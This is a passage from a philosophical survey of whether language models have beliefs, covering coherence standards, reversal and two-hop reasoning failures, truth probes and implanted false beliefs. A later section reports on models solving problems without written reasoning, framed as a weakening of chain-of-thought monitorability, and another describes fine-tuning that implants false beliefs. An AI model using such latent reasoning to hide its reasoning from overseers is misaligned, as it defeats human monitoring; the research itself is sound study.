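In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose a test for whether a network's internal representations count as beliefs. They ask whether the network marks sentences as true or false and uses those marks to generate text. A candidate representation is a pattern in the activations together with a method of decoding it, such as a probe.

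| Standard | What it requires | How a candidate could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded beliefs are mostly true where the model ought to know the answer | It marks "Paris is in France" as false |
| Coherence | They fit together across negations, combinations and rewordings | "The cup is to the right of the dog" gets a different mark from "the dog is to the left of the cup" |
| Uniformity | The same decoding works for every subject | It works for cities but not for numbers |
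| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output | Changing the mark on "umbrellas keep people dry" never affects its advice about rain |

The standards are matters of degree, and the better a candidate meets them overall, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

A probe's accuracy alone doesn't justify attributing beliefs to a network. Researchers measure accuracy on sentences whose truth nobody disputes, and on those sentences "true" coincides with "true and easy to look up" and "accepted by most Westerners", so an accurate probe may be tracking either of these instead of truth. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes with over 80% accuracy on common facts fell to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated sentences. Requiring coherence as well doesn't solve the problem, since what most Westerners accept is also fairly coherent.

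A network can meet the accuracy requirement and still be wrong about some things. A researcher could validate a probe on easy facts and then find that it marks "2,491 is prime" as true. That would be evidence that the network has a mistaken mathematical belief, which the possible-worlds model cannot represent.

An interpretationist has the least reason to accept the uniformity standard, because it concerns how a network stores its beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein defend it on practical grounds, arguing that without it nobody could decode what a model believes about subjects where the truth is unknown. Use is the hardest standard to test, because how a belief should affect the output depends on the model's goal. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs but behave differently.

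### How much coherence to ask for

The coherence standard requires full beliefs to be logically consistent "or near enough", and credences to obey the axioms of probability. Herrmann and Levinstein don't intend it to exclude everybody who isn't logically omniscient, as it would if taken strictly. But "near enough" must depend on more than the number of contradictions. Believing that Paris both is and isn't in France is far worse than believing that 2,491 is prime, although each involves one mistake. The formal models differ in whether they can explain why the first mistake is worse.

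| Formal model | What it would require of a coherent believer |
|---|---|
| Possible worlds | No contradictions, however well hidden |
| Impossible worlds with arbitrary lists | Nothing |
| Fragments | No contradictions within a fragment, however well hidden |
| Step counting | No contradictions that it can reach within its reasoning budget |
| Logical induction | No mistakes that an equally limited trader could exploit without limit |

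Step counting gives the most usable answer. The contradiction about Paris is a failure however many steps the model is allowed. Calling 2,491 prime is excusable in a single forward pass but not after the model has written out the divisions. A researcher would have to find the step limit by experiment, for instance by showing the model two of its own statements together and checking whether it recognises the conflict.

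A further question is why a language model ought to be coherent at all. Hofweber and colleagues point out that people learn from a world without contradictions, while a language model learns from text full of them. Incoherence may be appropriate for a model that only has to match its training text. But Hofweber and colleagues think that once a model's states are meant to be true, the norms of coherence apply to it just as they do to people.

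For credences, they rely on an argument that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. It measures inaccuracy by the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between credences and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. We can compare the earlier person, whose credences were 0.7 in p and 0.5 in ¬p, with somebody whose credences are 0.6 and 0.4.

| Credences in p and ¬p | Score if p is true | Score if p is false |
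|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

Lower scores are better, so the coherent pair does better whatever the facts are. Joyce proved that for every set of credences that breaks the probability axioms, some coherent set does better in every case.

The argument is too strong when applied to arithmetic. 2,491 is composite in every possible world, so certainty that it is composite is more accurate than any other credence in all of them. The argument therefore implies that anyone who is unsure because they have not yet found the factors is incoherent. A modeller can prevent this by also counting an impossible world where 2,491 is prime. If negation still works normally in every world, credences of 0.6 in "prime" and 0.4 in "composite" are no longer beaten in every world by a single alternative, but credences of 0.7 and 0.5 still are. How much coherence the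 argument demands therefore depends on which worlds are counted, and Hofweber and colleagues do not say which worlds a limited reasoner should have to consider.

They also explain that a failed test is hard to interpret, because a model may contradict itself either because it reasons badly or because it has faithfully learned contradictory text. They propose separating the two explanations by training new models on text whose degree of coherence is known.

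### One hidden belief behind sixteen answers

To measure a model's credence in p, Hofweber and colleagues ask it whether p is true and compare the probabilities of its possible replies. If forms of "yes" have a total probability of 0.45 and forms of "no" 0.15, the credence is 0.45 ÷ 0.60, or 0.75. This measure depends on a single question. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), Alex Smolin, an economist, and Bryan Wilder, a computer scientist, take the interpretationist's test more literally by asking whether one number per case can predict many different kinds of answer.

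They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given facts such as age and blood pressure history;
- whether a certain player in the game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, given the conversation so far;
- whether the average result of a social science experiment was higher in one condition than in the other.

For each case, they gave nine language models 16 separate prompts each. They asked for a probability in one prompt, a choice from five levels of likelihood in two, and a decision, such as whether to screen the patient, in the other 13. One of the decision prompts gave no rule, and the other 12 expressed each of four cut-offs in three ways. For a cut-off of one third, a prompt might tell the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%, state that missing a case is twice as bad as a needless test, or offer a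 bet that gains two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise.

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that the model has a hidden degree of belief z in each case, and that all 16 answers depend on z and otherwise only on chance. The stated probability varies around z. For a decision, with the odds of x defined as x ÷ (1 − x), the rule is:

odds of acting = (odds of z ÷ odds of the cut-off)ᵇ

The exponent b is always positive, so a stronger belief makes the action more likely. If z is 0.5 and the cut-off is one third, the odds at z are twice the odds at the cut-off, and the model acts 67% of the time when b is 1 and 89% when b is 3. When b is large, the model nearly always follows the cut-off. Smolin and Wilder estimated b and the actual cut-off from the answers, without assuming that the model obeyed the prompt.

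They fitted these numbers on some cases and tested them on others. In the test cases, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers to predict the 13 decisions, and then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions. For the most capable models, predictions also stayed accurate when the fitting had left out a way of posing the decision or a whole domain.

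The weaker models showed framing effects. Their actual cut-offs depended on how the prompt described the decision, and they often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent rule. This could be caution about betting, and it is compatible with the model having a stable belief but acting on it in different ways. The strongest models showed hardly any such effects. For the best of them, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive power of the full set of answers, which supports simply asking these models for a probability.

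This seems the best evidence so far that belief is a useful notion for predicting capable language models. However, the prompts tell the model to reason before it answers, so the evidence concerns beliefs formed with some reasoning. The experiment also doesn't test beliefs in logically related sentences, because every prompt about a case concerns the same fact. In one of the Werewolf games, a player who knows his own role has six others to consider, two of whom are werewolves. His credences that each of the six is a werewolf should add up to 2. A language model could have a hidden belief of 0.6 about each of them, which adds up to 3.6, and still pass the test by making decisions about each player that agree perfectly with that belief.

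### Reasons it cannot name and facts it gives up

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, also found predictable choices, but the models explained them less well. They asked smaller language models to choose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. From 400 such problems, they estimated how much weight a model puts on each attribute. Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy and 1 for safety, and drug A is one level better on efficacy while drug B is two levels better on safety. If the drugs are otherwise equal, A gains 1.5 points for efficacy and B gains 2 for safety, so the model should choose B, with safety as its main reason.

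On new problems, the predicted choice matched the model's choice 80.4% of the time, but the attribute the model named as most important matched the predicted attribute only 61% of the time. Models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, so their explanations were not random.

Freedman and Toni call this "superficial belief", meaning that the models act on fairly stable priorities but can report them only in part. The gap between the priorities and the reports may be smaller than it looks, because adding up weights is a simplification and may pick out the wrong reason. In any case, a model that misreports why it chose a drug is wrong about itself, but may still have ordinary beliefs about drugs.

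Stability over a long argument is a harder test. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk language models out of five well-established claims, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is not flat. Over 20 turns, the user appealed to friendship, questioned whether a language model can know anything, and used the model's earlier concessions against it, but never offered evidence about the claim itself. Eight models available in October 2025 all gave way at some point. Their successors in February 2026, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, often resisted the appeals to friendship but gave way to sceptical arguments about knowledge.

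The standard for giving way was low, because suspending judgment counted and one failure in five runs was enough. A model that fails in one run out of ten has a 41% chance of failing at least once in five. Sokol and colleagues did not test people, who might also say odd things after 20 such turns. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested.

Logicians are interested in how the models changed their answers. A user would get a model to agree that it has no real knowledge, and that something without real knowledge can't be sure the Moon landings happened. The model then dropped the claim that they happened. This restores consistency, but so would taking back one of the concessions, which is probably what most people would do. Coherence requires a believer to give up something, but none of the formal models of belief described here determines which belief to keep.

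### Who or what is the believer?

Suppose a language model calls 2,491 prime in one conversation and composite in another. It has contradicted itself only if the same believer made both claims. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares the candidates for the believer.

The trained weights are the obvious candidate for what holds the beliefs, but they do not change during a conversation, and the behaviour they produce varies greatly with the context. A particular piece of hardware is no better a candidate, because successive parts of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once. Philosophers therefore tend to favour the model as it runs in one conversation. Chalmers prefers the whole thread of the conversation, which can continue when the service switches to another model halfway through.

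Jonathan Birch rejects all of these. He argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little for a lasting believer. Beckmann and Butlin answer that the network also passes on the results of its earlier processing. At the 101st token, the language model Llama 3 70B can draw on 64,000 links to earlier positions. Birch could reply that the transcript and the weights determine everything those links carry, so another computer could recompute it. But the premises of the woman on her way to the museum also determine that it is closed, and she has not drawn that conclusion. It matters what a system has already worked out, and the stored results record that.

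A persona, such as the helpful assistant that developers train a model to be, might also be the believer. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, defend this possibility against Birch, who regards such characters as an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin take the idea seriously because researchers have found directions in a network's activations that correspond to character traits, and because training a model to write insecure code can give it a malicious character in unrelated conversations. The difficulty is deciding which personas have beliefs. If they all do, then when a model plays a medieval physician, that character believes that bloodletting treats disease.

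Smolin and Wilder had each of two models reason about the same case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers given after one piece still helped predict decisions made after another, though usually less well than answers given after the same piece. So the weights seem to fix much of what a model believes about a case, but the conversation also changes it.

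The choice of believer also affects how much coherence a researcher can demand. If each conversation is a separate believer, the two answers about 2,491 come from two agents who disagree, and neither has contradicted itself. If the weights are the believer, the same believer has given conflicting answers, which a modeller could attribute to different fragments or different reasoning budgets. Treating the conversation as the believer is better for asking whether an answer conflicted with what the model had worked out at the time, but anyone judging the model as a source of advice still has to compare its answers across conversations.

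## Which consequences of their beliefs language models fail to draw

Researchers can measure whether a language model's beliefs are closed under a rule of inference, whereas in a formal model of belief a logician stipulates it. They check that the language model believes certain premises, then count how often it also gives the right answer about their conclusion. The pattern of failures matters as much as the rate, because each account of limited belief implies a different pattern.

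| Explanation | Where the reasoner should fail | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing concept | Wherever the concept comes up, in any wording | Teaching the concept |
| Separate fragments | Where the premises belong to different bodies of information | Putting the premises side by side |
| Exhausted budget | Where the conclusion is many steps away | More computation, such as a chain of thought |

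### What a fair test needs

A language model that can't say where Russ's wife was born has failed to draw a conclusion only if it knows both whom Russ married and where that woman was born. Testers therefore have to ask about each premise separately.

Researchers also have to rule out that the model is remembering the answer. A model may have seen 2,491 in a table of factors and call it composite without calculating anything. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use the example of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could correctly answer the United States just because texts about her often mention that country. They exclude questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training text. Other researchers test models on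 invented facts, so that no earlier text can contain the conclusion.

A test for missed consequences must also use conclusions that actually follow. For example, "every whale is a mammal" does not imply that every mammal is a whale. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes this point about tests that swap the two halves of a sentence, which are fair only if the new question asks for the proper inverse of the original relation.

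Testers need to score answers with a chain of thought separately from answers without one, because a model that reaches a conclusion through written reasoning may not have believed it beforehand.

### Facts learned in one direction

The best-known failure from before 2025 is the reversal curse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about fictional celebrities, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". When the description came first in training, as in this example, GPT-3 gave the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first in training, it scored 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse, where it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

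Tests on real facts gave a weaker version of the same result. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For instance, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but couldn't name her son. This test is harder to interpret because GPT-4's developers may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals. But Llama-1 models without such training also did much better in one direction than the other.

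A missing concept can't explain why a model trained on "A is B" fails to infer "B is A", since GPT-4 reversed the original sentence without difficulty when Berglund and colleagues put it in the prompt. In controlled experiments, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also traces the failure to the order of words in training rather than to trouble with inverse relations. Running out of reasoning budget can't explain the failure either, because few inferences are shorter.

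Fragments look more promising, but the simple version also fails, because the two sentences about Abyssal Melodies are true in the same possible worlds, so any fragment that supports one supports the other. Elga and Rayo's access tables fit GPT-3's behavior. GPT-3 resembles Jack, who could give Beatrice Ogden's apartment when he heard her name but could not give her name when he heard the apartment.

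The reversal curse, in which a model can answer "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" but not "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", seems to be a counterexample to Hoek's rules, at least if they are meant to describe language models. Hoek's theory treats these as different questions, but the question whether Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother is part of both. By Hoek's rules, a model that can answer the first question should therefore carry that answer over to the second, provided it has any belief about the second at all.

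In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on both ordinary text and reversed text in which names kept their normal order. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks, but it doesn't show whether such a model has learned one fact that it can use in both directions or two separate facts.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, which examines the network's internals, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that the small model Gemma-3 4B still scored close to 0% on reversed questions after standard training. Also training it to fill in hidden words raised its score to 45.0% on facts about fictional celebrities. When the hidden words never included the answer to the reversed question, the score fell back to 0%.

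If the network had stored a single fact, its activations for the two directions should have been similar. They stayed far apart, and a probe couldn't distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues take this as a sign that the network stores the two directions as separate entries. They tested only for linear relations between activations, so a more complicated link could exist. Still, the result is evidence that the network contains something like the rows of an access table, and that the table describes more than the network's answers.

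### Combining two facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether models could combine two facts. They fine-tuned four language models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". To teach the task, they also included the combined question and its answer for 450 cases. For the example above, the combined question would be where Russ's spouse was born. They held out the combined questions for another 243 cases.

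The models recalled the individual facts in those cases perfectly and usually combined them correctly in a chain of thought, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Balesni and colleagues then used Llama 3 8B to vary where the two facts came from.

| Source of the two facts | Immediate answers to the combined question |
|---|---|
| Both from fine-tuning, in separate documents | No better than chance |
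| Both from fine-tuning, in the same document | Better than chance |
| Both in the prompt | Better than chance |
| One from fine-tuning, one from the original training | About 20% correct |

A theory of fragments that treats each document as a fragment would predict the first three rows. But the second row has another explanation. If the city follows Russ's name in the same document, the network can learn to associate the two directly, without any inference about Hay. The last row doesn't fit the simple theory, because its two facts come from different documents and even from different stages of training. Llama knew the second fact only about 65% of the time, so it drew roughly a third of the conclusions it had the facts to draw.

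A forward pass has to look up Hay first and then her birthplace. If the network stores the birthplace in an earlier layer than the marriage, it finds Hay too late to look up where she was born. If facts were stored in random layers, about half of the pairs should be in a workable order, yet the models performed at chance. Llama still failed when Balesni and colleagues forced it to learn the first facts in its earlier layers and the second facts in its later ones, so a lack of layers was probably not the cause.

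They suspect that the network learns to produce "Hay" as an answer in a form it can't use to start another lookup. Writing the name down removes the problem, because the model then reads it as an input. None of the logics distinguishes a belief that can serve as a conclusion from one that can serve as a premise. An access table could record the difference only after somebody had found it.

Balesni and colleagues warned that such an artificial set-up might exaggerate the failure, and newer models do much better with ordinary facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. The models had to answer without a chain of thought, and Greenblatt designed the questions so that guessing common answers would succeed less than 5% of the time.

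| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four facts, every model was at or near chance. The models seem to have a budget of a few reasoning steps, which usually grows from one model to the next, although Opus 4 beat its successor, Opus 4.5. The figures for Gemini are less certain because Greenblatt couldn't switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt counted an answer as wrong if any reasoning came back with it, but Gemini may sometimes have reasoned without returning any of that reasoning.

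The budget for a forward pass seems to depend more on how many steps have to wait for others than on the total number of steps, which is what Bjerring and Skipper's operator counts. Models are better at adding up several separately recalled facts than at following a chain of the same number of facts, even though adding takes at least as many steps. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death correctly 128 times out of 128. The network can look up 92 and 76 at the same time. Opus 4.5 was wrong every time when asked which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The lookup that yields "lead" has to wait for the sum, 82.

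### How much a model can do without writing

Greenblatt got the scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro by following each question with the numbers from 1 to 300. These numbers contain no information about the answer, but they raised Gemini's score on three facts from 18% to 34% and Opus 4's score on two facts from 17% to 31%. The extra tokens give the network more positions at which to compute, but no more layers. A realistic budget would therefore need at least two limits, one on positions and one on layers, a bit like the separate limits on time and memory in the logic of fast and slow thinking.

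Budgets have grown a good deal since then. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening, including their need to write out their reasoning on hard problems. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, says that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes.

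Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without a chain of thought as their perplexity falls, that is, as they get better at predicting text before any later training to follow instructions or solve problems. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence from several sources that supports this finding.

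Wang and colleagues found that some changes to a network's architecture also help. According to a press report that draganover cites, GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its activations through the same layers more than once. If so, it can take more successive steps in one forward pass than its number of layers suggests.

A researcher therefore can't assume that one model's computation budget applies to another. It is unsafe to infer that a recent model failed to combine two facts because it wrote nothing down, though Balesni and colleagues' results might have justified that inference for earlier models. The example of the woman on her way to the museum requires only two easy steps, and a current language model can very likely take both before it writes its first word. If it still recommends a visit, a lack of computation is a poor explanation.

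### When every premise is in the prompt

Language models sometimes fail to draw a conclusion even when its premises appear together in the prompt, which should remove any fragmentation. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave models arguments like "Socrates is human, all humans are mortal, therefore Socrates is mortal". When the prompt also contained irrelevant premises, the models tended to guess.

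To see why, Guo and colleagues trained a small three-layer network on similar problems. For a long time it guessed at random between the relevant and irrelevant chains, and then it quite suddenly reached 100% accuracy. Its three layers gave it enough computation for the task even while it was failing, but it lacked a way to ignore distractions. This is closest to the student who lacks a rule of algebra.

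Larger models have mostly acquired this skill. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 whole tables to search, such as a list of Nobel Prize winners in physics by year. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, Opus 4.5 correctly followed every chain of two or three links and more than 75% of chains of four, without writing any reasoning.

Harder puzzles still show a pattern that none of the logics would predict. In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) gave language models versions of the muddy children puzzle with ten participants. In the usual version, everyone sees everyone else, which allows a shortcut. Once the father has said that at least one child is muddy, a child who sees m muddy foreheads can say yes in round m + 1 if nobody has said yes earlier. A model can apply this formula without working out what the other children know.

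Most of the models in the main analysis did well on this version, even when Gabay and colleagues replaced the children with, for example, gymnasts waiting to learn who had reached a final. But every model's accuracy fell sharply when each participant could see only a random selection of the others. The formula doesn't work in that case, so the model has to go through the possibilities. The drop doesn't seem to come from having to reason more deeply about other minds, since these puzzles all stop at the third round and some of the usual ones go on to the tenth. With at least eight of the ten participants marked, there are 56 possible arrangements to keep track of, so a limited budget for reasoning may explain part of the drop.

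Logical structure can't explain why the story made a difference, because it is identical in every story. The same worlds are possible, the same answers rule them out, and the proof has the same length. Yet on the harder version, GPT-5 did better with unfamiliar stories, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did better with the classic ones. Gabay and colleagues suggest that a familiar story may prompt the wrong solution. A modeller could give each story its own fragment or its own impossible worlds, but would have to see the scores before knowing which ones to give GPT-5.

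### Beliefs that researchers put there

All these tests start from beliefs that are true, or that the researchers treat as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) implanted false beliefs, which makes it easier to tell where a conclusion came from. If a model that has learned that bakers bake cakes at 450°F recommends unusual safety rules for a bakery, it probably didn't get them from its original training.

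Their most successful method had another language model write about 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, set in a world where the claim was true. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and ordinary web text. They did this separately for 24 claims, ranging from invented recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law.

Llama usually acted on its new belief in tasks that never mentioned it. It used the wrong temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and took that temperature into account when estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. The belief that gravity follows an inverse-cube law affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. This makes sense because under such a law the slightest disturbance would send a planet out of a circular orbit.

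Most of the beliefs also survived challenge. Slocum and colleagues told Llama that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. In another test, a second model argued against the belief for four turns. Llama mostly kept its belief and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. When Slocum and colleagues only stated the false claim in the prompt, Llama also acted on it but often gave it up when challenged. This suggests that it had acted as if the claim were true without believing it, which is a good reason to include challenges in any test of belief. Standard probes classified most of the implanted claims as true, but probes built to detect implanted claims could still pick out all except the most plausible.

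The claim about gravity was less secure. Llama used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This result fits the theory of fragments better than any other in this area, and it resembles Lewis's conflicting beliefs about Nassau Street and the railway.

Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B and had it think for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, with instructions to look for contradictions. None of the ways they extended its reasoning consistently weakened the false beliefs. If these beliefs survived only because the model had no time to find the conflict with its other beliefs, more reasoning should have exposed it. Sometimes the conflict appeared in the reasoning itself, as when Qwen noted that 350°F was the common advice for cakes but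 still chose 450°F.

Llama may have read some of the distant consequences it appeared to infer. The documents came from detailed descriptions of each imaginary world, and those descriptions included some implications of the false claim. A stricter test would choose certain implications in advance and keep them out of the documents, much as Balesni and colleagues held back their combined questions.

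### Training a model on the consequences

Writing out the implications of a model's beliefs spoils a test of whether those beliefs are deductively closed, but it is a reasonable way to bring them closer to closure. In 2024, Afra Feyza Akyürek and colleagues proposed deductive closure training, in which a language model starts from documents and writes further statements that follow from or contradict them. The model then rates which statements are most likely to be true together, and is trained on those.

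In Bjerring and Skipper's notation, deductive closure training is meant to turn cases of ⟨n⟩B φ, where the model could reach φ in n steps, into cases of B φ. The model does the reasoning once, during training, and can later give the answer without repeating it. A wrong inference that passes the model's own check also becomes a stored belief.

Any belief has infinitely many consequences, so training a model on them one at a time can't make its beliefs closed under logic. Learning the general rule and applying it to new facts would be more useful, but the experiments on reversing facts and on combining two facts are discouraging. Balesni and colleagues trained models on 450 worked cases, but the models couldn't apply what they learned to the other 243, at least without a chain of thought. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained Gemma on many facts in both directions, but it still needed practice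 at recalling each remaining item before it could answer the reversed question. They suggest designing training that ties a fact to its reverse inside the network, so that learning one changes the other too.

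## Reading beliefs from a network's activations

When a language model answers a question correctly, it may have drawn the conclusion only because somebody asked. Researchers can also look for what the network had already worked out by using a probe, a program that reads the network's activations instead of its answers. But the probe may itself do some of the reasoning that researchers then credit to the network.

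### From activations to a verdict

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, describe the usual way to build a probe for truth:

1. Collect sentences whose truth nobody disputes, and label each one true (1) or false (0).
2. Run each sentence through the network and copy the activations at its last word from one chosen layer. Information in these networks flows from earlier words to later ones, so the last word's activations can draw on the whole sentence.
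3. Train the probe to turn those activations into a number between 0 and 1 that matches the label.
4. Test the probe on sentences about a subject it was not trained on.

The probe's input is the network's activations, not the sentence itself. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.

The network and the probe together form a knowledge algorithm. Given a sentence, it might return "Yes" if the probe's number is above 0.9, "No" if it is below 0.1, and "?" otherwise. Its result can differ from the model's output, which is necessary for detecting lies. The researcher still has to run the sentence through the network, so testing "2,491 is composite" presents that sentence to the network just as a question would.

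### Whose computation is it?

Suppose a network's activations encode the digits of 2,491 and nothing else about the number. A powerful probe could recover the digits, divide by the primes and correctly label "2,491 is composite" as true. But the probe would have done all the arithmetic, so its answer would be no reason to think that the network believed the statement.

Claude Shannon's standard theory of information doesn't distinguish this case from one where the network has found the factors. The digits determine whether the number is composite, so activations that encode the digits contain all the information about whether it is. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the similar example of intercepted coded messages. In Shannon's sense, the messages contain information about the enemy's plans, but only a reader who can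 break the code can use it.

Their remedy is to measure information relative to a set V of predictors that the reader is allowed to use. A predictor gives each possible answer a probability. Its surprise is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct answer, which is 0 if it was certain of that answer and 1 if it gave it 0.5. Then:

usable information = lowest average surprise without the activations − lowest average surprise with them

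Both minimums are taken over the predictors in V. For example, suppose two friends are each in London or Paris, with all four combinations equally likely. A network stores one number for each friend, +1 for London and −1 for Paris, and we want to read off whether the friends are in the same city. Without the activations, the best predictor assigns probability 0.5 and has an average surprise of 1. If V contains only linear probes, the activations don't help, because no weighted sum of the two numbers separates the matching pairs from the others, so the usable information is 0. If V also includes a probe that can multiply the two numbers, the usable information is 1, because the product is +1 exactly when the friends are in the same city.

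Researchers often choose linear probes because they can compute so little, but these probes can still make some simple inferences. Suppose a network stores a 1 for "the museum closes on Mondays" if it is true and a 0 if not, and does the same for "today is Monday". A linear probe can add the two numbers and output "Yes" for "it is Monday and the museum closes on Mondays" if the total is above 1.5. The probe itself would then have combined the premises, which is the step that the woman on her way to the museum has missed.

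A researcher can check for this by training the same kind of probe on an earlier layer. Xu and colleagues show that processing data can add usable information, as decoding a message does, even though in Shannon's theory it never adds information about anything else. If a linear probe can't recognise composite numbers from an early layer but can from a later one, the layers in between have probably done part of the computation. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a related measure, which counts only the usable information that one source adds to another. Here, the researcher would give the probe both the digits and the activations, then subtract the usable information it could get from the digits alone.

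Choosing V amounts to limiting how much reasoning the reader can do, and that limit can be too low as well as too high. As the same paper notes, activations may contain a lot of information in a form that a linear probe can't use. So when a linear probe finds nothing, the network may still have the answer in a form that its later layers can use. The most relevant V would be the set of functions those layers can compute, but nobody has a simple description of that set.

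### Implicit and explicit knowledge

*Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* (Hongler and Emil, 2025) also uses computation to distinguish two kinds of knowledge. A language model's explicit knowledge is what it will answer correctly with reasonably high probability when asked, such as how many legs an ant has. Its implicit knowledge is everything that some algorithm could compute from the probabilities the model gives to pieces of text.

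This second category is very large. Hongler and Emil note that a model that can recognise legal chess moves implicitly knows how to play perfectly, because an algorithm could use it to search every possible game. By the same reasoning, a model that can check a multiplication implicitly knows the factors of every number. This is logical omniscience again, but it is harmless as long as nobody assumes the model can use its implicit knowledge now. Hongler and Emil say chains of thought could go in either category, since they end in an explicit answer but produce it by running an algorithm on the model.

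In *Cognitive Training for Language Models*, Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) add a fixed computation budget to both definitions. They also suggest a way to extract beliefs from a model's probabilities that takes little compute. The researcher measures the probability the model assigns to a sentence after the words "The following statement is true", and again after "The following statement is false". If the probability is higher after the first, the method classifies the sentence as true. Averaging over several wordings makes the result depend less on any one of them.

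This method doesn't use a trained probe, so there is no risk that a probe does the arithmetic instead of the model. But a model trained on human text might assign "2,491 is prime" a higher probability after the word "true" just because people tend to call such numbers prime, and the method can't distinguish that from a belief about the number.

### Contrast-consistent search

Because an ordinary probe needs labels, it is limited to sentences that people can already judge. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) made an influential attempt to do without labels. Its method, contrast-consistent search, is based on the idea that truth has a logical structure that few other features share.

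They wrote each question twice, for example as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and copied the activations for both. To hide which version ended in "Yes", they subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each of those, and did the same for the "No" versions. A linear probe then gave a number y to the "Yes" version and n to the "No" version. Training adjusted the probe to make this loss as small as possible, on average over all the questions:

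loss = (y + n − 1)² + (the smaller of y and n)²

The first term penalises a probe whose two numbers do not add up to 1. A probe could satisfy this term by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises low confidence.

| y and n | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

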